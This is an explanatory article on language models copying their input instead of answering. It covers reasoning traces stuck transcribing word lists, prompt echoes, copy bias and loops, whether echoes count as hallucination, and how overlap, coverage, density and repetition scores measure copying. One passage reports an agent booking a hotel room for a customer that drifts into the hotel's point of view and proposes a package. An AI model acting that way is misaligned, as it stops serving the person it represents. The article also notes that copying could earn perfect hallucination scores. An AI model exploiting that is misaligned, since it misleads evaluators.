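# When language models repeat their input instead of answering, and how long inputs affect it

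## What does it look like when a model repeats its input instead of answering?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes repeat their input instead of doing the task it describes. The input, or prompt, is everything a model receives, including instructions, documents, tables and the question itself. Input copying means any output that reproduces stretches of the input. It is a problem when the model copies instead of doing the task, but much of it is harmless, such as quoting a contract clause to support an answer.

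*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from an extreme case. A Qwen3.5 model from Alibaba was given a long list of nonsense words separated by dots and asked for the three most frequent. The right answer was hldjac, rufrpd and ubpnvh. The model restated the task, proposed to list and count the words, and then copied out thousands of them until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. The output's overlap rate, roughly the share of its short runs of text that also occur in the input, was 97.6%.

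A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. An invented word like hldjac usually takes several tokens. The context length is the number of tokens in the input, here about 32,000, and the context window is the most a model accepts. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the input and what it has written so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick others.

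Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The model was copying the word list into this trace. The trace counts toward the limit on how much the model can write, so a trace that reaches the limit leaves no room for an answer. The list was also about twice as long as the limit, so the model could hardly have finished copying it.

The task comes from *RULER*, a set of tests for long inputs that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built at NVIDIA. Their toy version is a string of fifteen items such as aaa, bbb and ccc, in which aaa, ccc and iii appear most often. In the full version, the word of rank *k* appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², and the top-ranked word becomes filler, which explains the dots. By that formula, the three target words make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the list, and the next word about 2%. The standard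 wording, which *Learning how to Forget* (2026) reproduces, ends with the opening of the answer, so the model only has to supply three words.

Fang and colleagues also ran two other versions of the model on the same list. They had trained one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs, and had scored it only on whether its answer was right. This accuracy-trained version copied nothing (0% overlap). It wrote a numbered plan and listed some likely candidates, the first three of which were the correct answer. From about the 800th token, it repeated "hldjac" until it too ran out of tokens.

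The other version, whose training also penalised copying from irrelevant parts of the input, answered correctly after 2,920 tokens with an overlap of 0.6%. In its trace, the model describes a procedure (remove the dots, count, sort, pick the top three) and then says each word is correct. The printed excerpt contains no tally, so it is better evidence that the model avoided getting stuck than that it counted anything. The team chose this case to illustrate its own training method, so it shows what the failure looks like but not how often it happens.

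### The forms it takes

Copying can also appear in the answer, where the user sees it. In a prompt echo, the answer begins by repeating the prompt, or a long first part of it, though nobody asked for that. Suppose the prompt is "Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy. Let me know if you'd like more detail!" A model that echoes sends back the same two sentences. A better reply would ask what the user wants.

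In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) produced prompts like that invented example by feeding a model's answer back to it as a new prompt, ten times in a row. These prompts tend to read like a helpful assistant's remarks and contain no request. Google's small Gemma 3n E4B model echoed its input in about 9% of its replies to such prompts at temperature 1, compared with 1% for standalone texts such as tutorials and code snippets. The team built both sets to provoke echoes, so neither figure estimates how often models echo in ordinary use.

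Okulska and colleagues count a response as a full echo only if it begins with the complete prompt, and as a partial echo only if it begins with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *Evaluation Framework of Large Language Models in Medical Documentation*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined 33 emergency-department records written by the Korean model HyperCLOVA X from simulated patient data. In one example, the entry for past medical history should have been just "None", but the model first repeated the instruction to include a structured history of past surgeries and diagnosed conditions. Okulska's test would miss this because the record does not begin with the prompt, but it is plainly the same kind of error. Seo's team counted 17 of these among 212 errors, and their number had almost no relation to the scores that doctors gave the records.

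In the word-list case, the model engaged in repetitive copying, transcribing much of its input into the reasoning trace instead of working on the problem. Someone who sees only the final answer may notice just a long wait, or never get an answer. Restating the question before solving it is a much more common and mostly harmless kind of repetition. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 71% to 86% of traces from three open reasoning models working on school mathematics problems began this way. One trace starts by noting that the problem asks for the radius of a cylindrical can, then goes over the given quantities before continuing. In the model the team analysed most closely, these openings averaged about 220 tokens. The word-list trace was about 75 times as long, and nearly all of it was copied from the input.

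A model may also return the answer from a worked example in the prompt instead of answering the real question. Prompts often include such an example to show what a good reply looks like. Hsieh and colleagues saw this when they asked the open model Yi-34B for the ten most common words in a list. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its outputs were a string from the example at the top. This never happened with short inputs. When they deleted the example, the model copied the beginning of the input instead.

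This form of repetition can also occur with short inputs. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a tiny made-up language in which the prompt defines the ending "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt then shows that "big one zud" is zud-or-um and asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the ending of the nearest example gives wug-or-um. The team compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models put at least 70% of the pair's combined probability on the copied ending, eight put at most 30% there, and three fell in between. Model size alone did not determine the preference, as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model preferred the copied ending and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did not. The test compared only these two answers, so a model that writes freely may produce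 something else.

A model can also copy a whole line of argument from its input, and may reach a correct conclusion without deriving it. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that received a worked solution about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers, followed by a different problem about the same digits and divisibility by 22. The model carried over the idea of two groups that each add up to around 18 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each sum to 18. This is true in the new problem, but it follows from the rule for divisibility by 11, which the model had not applied.

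In the smallest case, a model repeats a single item from its input when the task calls for something else. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) asked models for the one element missing from a shuffled list, such as 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, where the answer is 2. A model that replies "7" has returned a list item as if it were new. The same thing happens when a user lists the films they have seen, asks for another, and gets one of their own back. Such a reply is always a mistake, even when many other films would have been good suggestions. Sileo found that the leading models of mid-2024 started doing this at around 100 items.

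### Failures that look similar

The accuracy-trained model that wrote "hldjac" thousands of times shows self-repetition, in which a model repeats its own earlier output, often in a loop. The word came from the list, but the chain of repeats did not, which is presumably why the overlap rate was zero. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping when it contains the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. In one of their examples, a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, works on a contest problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. It started sensibly, kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and then repeated that statement endlessly. At temperature zero, the model looped in 30% of its responses to such problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on. Loops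 became rarer as the temperature rose.

Temperature also matters for prompt echoes, which were more frequent at 0 or 0.3 than at 1 in most of the combinations that Okulska and colleagues tested. An echo may therefore be the model's most probable reply rather than an unlikely one.

Fabrication is in one respect the opposite of copying, because the output states something that neither the input nor the facts support. Seo's medical records contain both. In one record, the social history should have mentioned only that the patient had not travelled, but the model added that the patient did not smoke or drink, which nothing in the data indicated. Fabrications were the most common errors in the study, at 75 of 212. They are also harder to spot than an instruction copied into a patient's file, because a line such as "Smoking: none" looks normal there.

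Repeating the prompt is different from reciting training data. Nicholas Carlini and others showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce passages verbatim from the text they learned from. This can expose material that the user never supplied, whereas a prompt echo returns text the user already has. The two can be hard to tell apart when a prompt resembles something in the training data. Okulska and colleagues checked for such resemblances before concluding that copying from the prompt was mostly responsible.

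When a user asks a model to quote a paragraph word for word, copying is the correct response. Models sometimes copy inaccurately, and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the text gets longer or contains more repeated passages. A model that copies its input unasked is therefore not necessarily good at copying. The same output can be right or wrong depending on the instruction, so a reader needs to see the instruction to identify the failure.

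### One behaviour, several names

Researchers studying these behaviours in different settings use different terms for them, so a search for one term will miss most of the work that uses the others. Sileo's term for returned list items is "attention overflow", which refers to a proposed cause. To avoid repeats, a model has to compare each candidate with every item at once. Research on learning from examples in the prompt uses the term "copy bias", as in the title of *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024). *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) defines this bias as copying wording from the examples without learning the task behind them. Hsieh and colleagues refer only to a "tendency to copy from context".

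"Echoing" causes more confusion, because it also names behaviors that don't involve copying or aren't failures to answer. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) use the word for cases where an AI agent talking to another agent drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's. In their hotel example, an agent booking a room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The customer's agent took over the hotel's point of view, but it need not have copied a single sentence. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and setting.

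The word is also used for deliberate repetition meant to improve answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt twice in a row. With reasoning switched off, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 pairings of a model with a test and fell significantly in none. Here the person repeats the prompt, and the model's answers were no longer than before.

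## Does repeating the input count as hallucination?

Whether repeating the input counts as hallucination depends on the definition. If hallucination means false or unsupported content, a model that returns its input unchanged has not hallucinated, because everything in the output came from the input. Broader definitions also cover replies that depart from what the user asked for, which includes repeating the input instead of answering. Researchers use both definitions, so a published hallucination rate may or may not include repeated input.

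An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A user pastes in this table and asks which region's sales grew:

| Region | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 55 |
| South | 62 | 48 |

The answer is North. The model instead sends back the table, with every figure correct, and stops.

### How the main definitions apply to an echoed table

In everyday use, a hallucination is false or misleading content that a chatbot presents as fact. The echoed table contains nothing false, so it does not qualify. If the user had mistyped 55 as 550, the echo would repeat a false figure and could qualify, even though the mistake was the user's, because this definition depends on whether the output is accurate, not on whether it matches the input.

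Researchers working on summarisation and translation needed a test that compares the output with a particular document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions. Extrinsic additions can be true and even useful, but a reader cannot check them against the source.

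The echoed table neither contradicts the source nor adds to it. Ji and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source, as the opposite of hallucination, and by that standard an exact copy is fully faithful. Both of their types of hallucination depend on a comparison with the source, so the table fits neither, even if one could argue that it is a nonsensical reply to a question. They use a separate term, "degeneration", for text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They do classify one kind of verbatim copying as hallucination, which is when a model recites someone's real email address from its training data, because the address does not appear in the source.

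However, the copy has to be exact. If the model wrote 68 instead of 62 for South, the output would be both an echo and an intrinsic hallucination. Models copy long texts less accurately than short ones, so a long echo may well contain a few such errors.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader scheme, under which the echoed table does count as a hallucination. Its first category, factuality hallucination, covers claims that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. Its second, faithfulness hallucination, covers output that departs from the user's instruction, conflicts with the context the user provided, or contradicts itself. In the survey's example of a departure from the instruction, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital is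 Paris. The reply is true, but it answers the question instead of translating it. The echoed table is likewise correct but does not do the task, so it is a faithfulness hallucination.

The disagreement depends on whether the instruction counts as part of the source. Many earlier systems did a single task, such as summarising, so the source was the document. A chatbot receives the instruction and the document in the same prompt, and Huang and colleagues argue that definitions designed for single tasks no longer fit. It seems reasonable to say that a reply that ignores the instruction conflicts with part of the input. But this makes the category very wide. Another of their examples is a model that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. If hallucination includes arithmetic slips and ignored instructions, the word comes close to meaning "error", and a high hallucination rate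 no longer indicates that a model makes things up.

Later work has not settled the question. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, presents both schemes, so it could support either answer. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) includes "input-conflicting hallucination", in which the output does not address what the user asked. In its example, the user asks how many times the letter t occurs in "Artificial Intelligence", and the model describes branches of AI. An echoed table would fit this type. By contrast, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) observes that recent work on language models had used "hallucination" only for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions.

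*LAAF* (2026), a review of ways to make language-model applications accountable, defines a hallucination as fluent output unsupported by the model's input, the documents it retrieved or the world. It also lists "accurate but unresponsive" output as one of five types of hallucination. The echoed table fits that type but not the definition. The review also found that earlier studies differed too much in their definitions, prompts and subject areas to combine their results into one overall frequency.

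### What researchers call it in practice

Few studies explicitly call repeated input a hallucination. The clearest case is *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech that tested whether new words confuse language models. Each of its 341 sentence pairs differed in a single word, which was ordinary in one sentence and a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", in the other. The models had to classify each sentence as "respectful" or "toxic". The researchers counted any answer that did not follow this instruction as a hallucination, and gave the example of a model that repeats the instruction without classifying anything.

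By this measure, GPT-4o hallucinated on at least one sentence in 0.29% of the pairs (a single pair), and DeepSeek LLM-7b did so in 98.82%. The rate was 33.53% for FLAN-Alpaca-large and 34.71% for mT0-small, two small open models, while three others never failed. The study's main results table lists DeepSeek LLM-7b at only 1.17% because it counts only cases where the model followed the instruction for the original sentence but failed on the one with the new word, and DeepSeek LLM-7b usually failed on both.

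None of these figures shows how often a model repeated its input. An answer could also fail by refusing, inventing a third label, rambling about the sentence, or perhaps giving the right label inside a longer sentence when the team wanted one word. The paper links to the base version of DeepSeek LLM-7b, and base models learn to continue text without further training to follow instructions, which may explain why it did so badly. On HateCheck, a separate hate-speech test, only 0.54% of its outputs had the expected form. The reported hallucination rate of 98.82% of pairs means that the model almost never gave a usable label, but someone who read only that figure might think it made many false claims. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use the more precise term "non-response" at one point.

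*ECHO* (2026) also applies the word "hallucination" to repetition, but to a model repeating its own output rather than its input. ECHO is a system that writes chest X-ray reports, and its name is unrelated to prompt echoes. Its developers found two main patterns of hallucination: wrongly identified symptoms and endless loops of repeated text. Ji and colleagues would have called the loops degeneration.

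*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes repetition from hallucination in financial summaries, even though the repeated text came largely from the input. Li and Liu trained several versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on financial material and had them summarise 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real company filings. The version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing often inserted boilerplate figures unrelated to the text. In one case, the source reported that a company's data-centre revenue had risen by 142%, but the summary gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%, neither of which was in the source.

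Another version, trained on 3,500 examples of the same kind, failed differently. By the researchers' count, it repeated one sentence pattern until it reached its output limit on all 27 synthetic inputs, but it rarely did so on text from real filings. The values in the repeated sentences mostly matched the input. This failure combines copying from the input with self-repetition, and Li and Liu call it "orthogonal" to hallucination, meaning that the two can vary independently. They suspect that the model had learned the form of the synthetic summaries too well without learning when to stop.

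The looping also distorted the hallucination score. Li and Liu counted a summary as an overt hallucination if it contained an amount of money that was not in the input. The rate fell from 82.5% with 1,000 training examples to 64.6% with 3,500, but they warn against reading the drop as evidence that the model had become less prone to inventing things. They point out that a model that repeats one sentence for its whole output has fewer chances to invent anything. Such a model also leaves out most of what the summary should contain.

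Researchers who study echoes directly tend to give them their own label. Okulska and colleagues treat prompt echoing as a separate failure mode, and note that Dai and Fan (2026) also reported echoes among the natural failures of models that had to follow rules over a long stretch. The study of Korean emergency-department records also counted echoed instructions separately from fabrications. Separating the two seems more useful, because readers are more likely to miss a fabrication than an echo.

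### Scores that miss repeated input

The choice of definition matters in practice because many hallucination scores measure only unsupported text. A model can get a perfect score by simply copying its input.

*SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested whether 14 open models could find the phrases in a text that express emotion. In "What an amazing accomplishment!", for example, the phrase is "amazing accomplishment". The paper defined the hallucination rate as the share of returned phrases that do not appear in the original text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The highest rate on single sentences was 16.3%, from the small model Phi-4-mini. A model that returned the entire text as one phrase would score 0%, the best possible result, without identifying the emotional phrases.

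This would show in the benchmark's main score, F1, which combines the share of returned words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model found. Suppose a passage has 80 words and the human annotators marked one four-word phrase. A model that returns the whole passage finds all four words, but only 5% of the words it returns are correct, so its F1 is about 0.10 out of 1. If the annotators had marked two four-word phrases, the score would be about 0.05, because SEER also penalises a model for returning the wrong number of phrases.

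SEER's results include a milder version of the same problem. In passages of five sentences, models marked emotional phrases in up to half of the sentences that annotators considered neutral. SEER did not count these mistakes as hallucinations if the model had copied the phrases exactly. But models with lower hallucination rates also tended to have higher F1 scores, so the results don't suggest that any model gained an advantage by copying everything. In another version of the benchmark, the model must reproduce the whole passage and put markers around the emotional phrases. Copying is part of that task, and a model can lose the entire score for changing a word.

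The same gap exists in a widely used ranking. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023 (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Models summarise documents, and a detection model called HHEM estimates how likely each summary is to be consistent with its source, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Vectara, *Hallucination evaluation*). According to the leaderboard's page, *Hallucination leaderboard*, a model that simply copied and pasted from the original would score 100%, because it would by definition have no hallucinations.

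That answer is sensible if the aim is to detect fabrication, which copying can reduce, but it means that a top score is not evidence of a good summary. The organisers removed empty and very short responses and used only documents that every model had summarised. These steps stop models from scoring highly by writing little or nothing, but they would not catch a long copy.

For a newer version of the leaderboard, Vectara changed the prompt to limit summaries to 20% of the original's length. It also reports an answer rate, so that readers can see when a model keeps its hallucination rate down by refusing difficult articles. A complete copy would break the length limit, but it would still contain no unsupported claims for HHEM to detect. A model could also stay within the limit by copying the first fifth of an article word for word. That might be a decent summary of a news story that puts the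 main facts first, but it could leave out the findings of a report that puts them at the end.

Automatic checks can also make the opposite mistake and treat correct copying as hallucination. Li and Liu's detector flagged 35% of the original Mistral model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts of money. The researchers inspected these cases and found that the model had faithfully reproduced figures from the source. The detector had flagged the summaries because of how the amounts were written.

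### Two separate questions

These problems are easier to handle with two questions instead of one. Does the input support the content of the reply? And does the reply do what the user asked? The sales table gives an example of each combination:

| | The reply does the task | The reply does not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The input supports the content** | Good answer: "North grew, from 40 to 55." | Echo: the table, unchanged. Refusal: "I can't help with that." |
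| **The input does not support the content** | Fabrication within an answer: "North grew because it opened two new shops." | Fabrication beside the point: "The company will soon expand into the East." |

A refusal shares a cell with the echo because it makes no claim about sales that the table could contradict. A refusal that gave a false reason, such as that the table had no figures for the second quarter, would belong in the cell below. Huang and colleagues exclude departures from the instruction that serve safety guidelines, so a refusal on those grounds is not a hallucination even under their broad definition. Users can see from a refusal that no answer is coming, but they may have to read through a long echo to find that out. Telling the two apart automatically requires measuring how much of the output matches the input, because both would get a perfect score on a test for unsupported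 content.

Repetitive copying in a reasoning trace belongs in the same category as echoing the input if the model never reaches an answer. If the model eventually gives the right answer, it has done the task, and the copying has only used extra time and tokens. Many real outputs also don't fit into one category. In the Korean medical record, for example, the model repeated an instruction before the correct entry, "None", so it did the task but also added text that didn't belong in the file.

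For the first question, support has to include established facts as well as the input when a task calls for outside knowledge. If a prompt only asks for a translation and the model replies that Paris is the capital of France, the prompt doesn't support the reply, but the reply is true, so it would be wrong to call it a fabrication. It belongs in the same cell as the echo, because its content is correct but doesn't do what the user asked.

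## How is copying from the input measured?

Most measures of input copying compare the output with the input and count the stretches of text they share. These measures differ in how long a stretch must be to count and where it must appear, so two of them can give the same output opposite scores. Researchers also measure self-repetition, which is repetition within the output alone, and some use another language model to sort the failures into types.

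A small example makes the differences visible. A prompt contains a sales table followed by a question:

> Region Sales North 40 South 55 East 30 Which region sold most ?

To keep the counting simple, each word, number and punctuation mark is one token here, which makes 13 tokens. The right answer is South. A model might produce any of these outputs:

| Name | Output | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Copied table | Region Sales North 40 South 55 East 30 | Repeats the table and never answers |
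| Quoted answer | South 55 East 30 so the answer is South | Correct, with a quotation from the table |
| Loop | South South South South South South | Names the right region but gets stuck |
| Invented region | West sold most with 70 | Fabrication |
| One-word answer | South | Correct |

### Overlap rate

Fang and colleagues measured copying in reasoning traces with the overlap rate. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The team collected all the distinct n-grams in the input, then moved a window of *n* tokens along the trace, one token at a time, and counted the windows whose contents were in the collection:

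> overlap rate = matching windows ÷ all windows

A trace of *m* tokens has *m* − *n* + 1 windows of *n* tokens. With *n* = 3, the copied table has six windows ("Region Sales North", "Sales North 40" and so on). All six occur in the input, so the table scores 6/6, or 100%. The quoted answer has seven windows, but only "South 55 East" and "55 East 30" occur in the input, so it scores 2/7, or 29%. The loop scores 0/4 because "South South South" does not occur in the input. The invented region scores 0/3. The one-word answer gets no score because it is too short to contain a 3-gram.

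A low overlap rate is therefore no guarantee of a good answer, since the loop and the fabrication both score zero.

Fang and colleagues report the rate for *n* = 3, to measure overall copying, and for *n* = 10, which they regard as unambiguous evidence of deliberate transcription. The 10-gram rate is much stricter, and none of the five outputs would get a score because they all have fewer than ten tokens. A single copying error spoils every window that contains it, up to three 3-grams or ten 10-grams. If the copied table had 56 instead of 55, its 3-gram overlap would fall from 100% to 50%, although seven of its eight tokens would still be right.

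Overlap also depends on how words are split into tokens. If hldjac takes three or more tokens, a model could produce a 3-gram match by naming it once, so the 0% overlap of the looping trace in the word-list task probably counts only matches longer than three tokens.

The overlap rate does not depend on where a match comes from or how often the model has already used it. Suppose the model writes "South 55 East 30" three times in a row. Six of the ten 3-grams match, so the output scores 60%, although most people would call it a loop. The longer the repeated passage, the closer the score gets to 100%. The rate is also a share of the output, so a 50-token trace that quotes one clause can score higher than a 50,000-token trace with 20,000 copied tokens.

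To find out whether models copied the useful parts of the input, Fang's team split each input into key evidence, the parts needed to answer the question, and distractor text, which is everything else. They computed the 10-gram overlap with each part and divided one by the other:

> grounding ratio = overlap with key evidence ÷ overlap with distractor text

A higher ratio means more selective copying. The ratio doesn't measure how much the model copies, because overlaps of 2% and 1% produce the same ratio as 60% and 30%. Calculating it also requires knowing exactly which sentences matter. That was easy in this study, because a program generated the problems and recorded where it put the relevant facts. For most real documents, someone would have to mark the key evidence first. In the sales table, the model needs every figure to find the largest one, so there is hardly any distractor text to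 compare with.

### The prefix rule for echoes

Okulska and colleagues look only at the start of an answer. An answer is a full echo if it begins by repeating the whole prompt, and a partial echo if it begins by repeating at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. For a 13-token prompt, a partial echo needs at least six matching tokens (40% is 5.2). The copied table matches the first eight (62%), so it is a partial echo. The other four outputs differ from the prompt at the first token, so none of them is an echo.

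This rule is easy to apply, and it does not count a quotation in the middle of an answer as an echo. But a single introductory word can change the result. If the model had written "Sure :" before the table, the answer would no longer count as an echo, though its 3-gram overlap would still be 6/8. The team acknowledges that the rule also excludes paraphrases of the prompt, copies of its later parts and more scattered repetition.

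The researchers used a looser rule to choose one of their two sets of echo-prone prompts. They kept a prompt if at least one of ten sampled answers contained, anywhere, an unbroken stretch of at least 40% of the prompt. An answer of "Sure :" followed by the table would pass. Some prompts may therefore have entered the set without ever producing a strict echo, which could be one reason echo rates on that set were low.

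Length can also distort the labels. If a user writes "Hello !" and the model replies "Hello !", the reply counts as a full echo even though it is a normal answer. The team avoided such cases in this set by requiring at least 24 tokens per prompt. But it accepted prompts of up to 192 tokens and, in the main experiment, stopped answers after 160, so even an exact copy of the longest prompts would be cut off and count as a partial echo.

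### Coverage and density

Researchers who study news summaries had a similar problem years earlier, when they wanted to know how much of a summary came straight from the article. The method in Grusky, Naaman and Artzi's *Newsroom* (2018) starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run from there that also occurs in the article. This run is a fragment. The search then continues with the next word after it, skipping any word that the article does not contain. Two scores follow from the lengths of the fragments:

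> coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the summary
>
> density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the summary

Coverage is the share of words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment. Long copied passages therefore raise density sharply. The copied table is one fragment of eight words, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 64/8 = 8. The quoted answer has nine words, including one fragment of four words and another of one word, the final "South". Its coverage is 5/9, or 0.56, and its density is (16 + 1)/9, or about 1.9.

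Because a fragment can be a single word, coverage counts matches that the 3-gram overlap does not. The loop is six one-word fragments, so its coverage is 1, like the copied table's, but its density is only 1. The correct one-word answer also has a coverage and density of 1. Even the invented region has a coverage of 0.4, because the words "sold most" match the input.

An output can also have high coverage when the input does not support it. Grusky and colleagues point out that a writer can rearrange words from an article to express ideas that are not in it. For example, "East sold most" has a coverage of 1 but is false.

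In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same formulas to answers that models write from supplied documents. They call the scores copy coverage and copy density. They want high scores because they want answers to quote their sources, whereas Fang's team treated high overlap mostly as a sign of a problem. Because a long quotation can be irrelevant, Long's team also measures how relevant the answer is to the question and how fluently it reads.

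### Repetition within the output

None of these scores reliably identifies a loop. For that, researchers compare the output with itself. A common measure is Rep-*n*, the share of n-grams in an output that are repeats:

> Rep-*n* = 1 − (distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams)

All four 3-grams in the loop are "South South South", so its Rep-3 is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The copied table has six different 3-grams, so its Rep-3 is 0% and the measure does not detect the copying.

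The reverse mistake is also possible, because repetition in the output may come from the input. *ETHIC* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks that require using almost all of a long text. One task was to list every item of a certain kind, such as the names of characters in a novel or the numbers of patients in a set of medical studies. Of the models tested, GPT-4o had the highest Rep-*n* on this task, at 90.9%, which means only about 9% of the n-grams in its output were distinct. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest, at 27.9%. Lee and colleagues interpreted the high scores as degeneration, the unreasonable repetition of text.

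That may well be right for many of the outputs, but Rep-*n* cannot establish it. Suppose a story contains the sentences "Anna met Boris. Anna left. Boris called Anna." A model that writes down each name in order will produce "Anna Boris Anna Boris Anna", and a model stuck in a loop can produce the same list. The 3-gram overlap doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It is zero in both, because three names never appear in a row in the story.

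A third possibility is that the wording of the instructions led to repeated answers. For novels, the instruction was to list every unique name, but for medical studies it was to list every integer that referred to a count of people, with no mention of duplicates. If five studies each had 30 patients, a model that wrote "30" five times might have been following the instruction, even though the answer key listed each number once.

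A high Rep-*n* was not a reliable sign of a bad list, either. GPT-4o had a high Rep-*n* but the second-best accuracy on the task, with an F1 score of 49.5%. Phi-3.5-mini had the worst accuracy, 11.7%, and the second-lowest Rep-*n*. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing the order of the items in the output with their order in the text.

For the summarising task, Lee's team used a related measure called Rep-*r*, the share of tokens that belong to a two-token sequence appearing more than once in the output. The models scored between 43% and 68%. These scores are hard to interpret without comparing them with human writing, because any long English text repeats pairs such as "of the".

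Another approach combines repetition with accuracy. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, first calculate a repetition ratio, the share of an output's characters that belong to immediate repeats, not counting the first occurrence. The software looks for passages of at least five characters that occur again straight away, and for runs of at least five spaces or punctuation marks. The repetition-aware performance score, RAP, then reduces the ordinary score *P*:

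> RAP = *P* × (1 − repetition ratio)³

In the paper's example, a model is asked which currency Panama uses. It correctly names the balboa and the US dollar, but it repeats "United States Dollar" and ends with a row of dots. The repetition ratio is 0.373, which reduces an accuracy of 100% to a RAP of about 25%. In the sales example, 30 of the loop's 35 characters (including spaces) are repeats. If a grader accepted "South", the accuracy would be 100% but the RAP would be 0.3%.

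If the accuracy check only tests whether the output contains the word "South", the copied table scores 100%, and RAP doesn't lower that score because the table contains no immediate repeats. RAP can also penalise good answers. A table in Markdown, a common format for chatbot output, has a line of dashes and vertical bars under its header, and the software counts this line as repetition.

An average can hide whether a model repeats a little in many responses or a lot in a few, so the ranking of models can depend on whether one counts responses or characters. In the experiments behind RAP, 3.8% of one Gemma model's responses contained repetition, but the repeated text made up 91.5% of all the characters it wrote. For Llama-3-70B, 30% of responses contained some repetition, but it made up only 1.3% of the characters.

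### The scores side by side

| Output | 3-gram overlap | Echo | Coverage | Density | Rep-3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied table | 100% | Partial | 1 | 8 | 0% | No |
| Quoted answer | 29% | No | 0.56 | 1.9 | 0% | Yes |
| Loop | 0% | No | 1 | 1 | 75% | Names the right region |
| Invented region | 0% | No | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% | No |
| One-word answer | No score | No | 1 | 1 | No score | Yes |

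No single measure of copying or repetition separates the two good answers from the three failures, but overlap is informative when combined with correctness and self-repetition. High overlap without an answer suggests harmful copying, and a high Rep-3 identifies the loop. The fabrication can be detected only by checking whether the answer is correct. Whether copying is a failure also depends on the task. If the prompt had asked the model to copy out the table, the first output would have the same scores but would be the only correct one.

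### Sorting failures with a judge model

Some researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades or classifies other models' outputs. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) at the software company Databricks had models answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers read several of the outputs, defined categories of failure, and had GPT-4o sort all the failures into them. The categories included wrong answers, refusals, repeated content, random content and failures to follow the instruction.

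A judge can recognise problems that token matching misses. When asked for the top scorer at the 2014 World Cup, the model DBRX described a table of World Cup goalscorers and named three players from it, but not James Rodríguez, the right answer. The team counted this as a failure to follow the instruction. Much of the description was in the model's own words, so its 10-gram overlap with the input might have been low.

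However, Leng and colleagues had no category for copied input. Their "repeated content" category meant nonsensical repetition, as when Mixtral-8x7B responded to a question about *On the Origin of Species* by repeating the Chinese character for "dream". But when they looked more closely at DBRX's repeated and random outputs, they found attempts to summarise the documents, with repeated sentences.

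The judge could hardly have identified copying anyway, because its prompt contained the question, the expected answer and the model's answer, but not the documents. If the question was "Which region sold most?", the expected answer was "South" and the model's answer was a copied table, the judge could not tell whether the figures came from the input or were made up. It also sorted only the failures, so it would have missed pages of needless copying that ended in a correct answer. A judge meant to detect copying needs the whole input in its prompt and a category for copying, and someone should check a sample of its labels by hand.

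### Matches without copying

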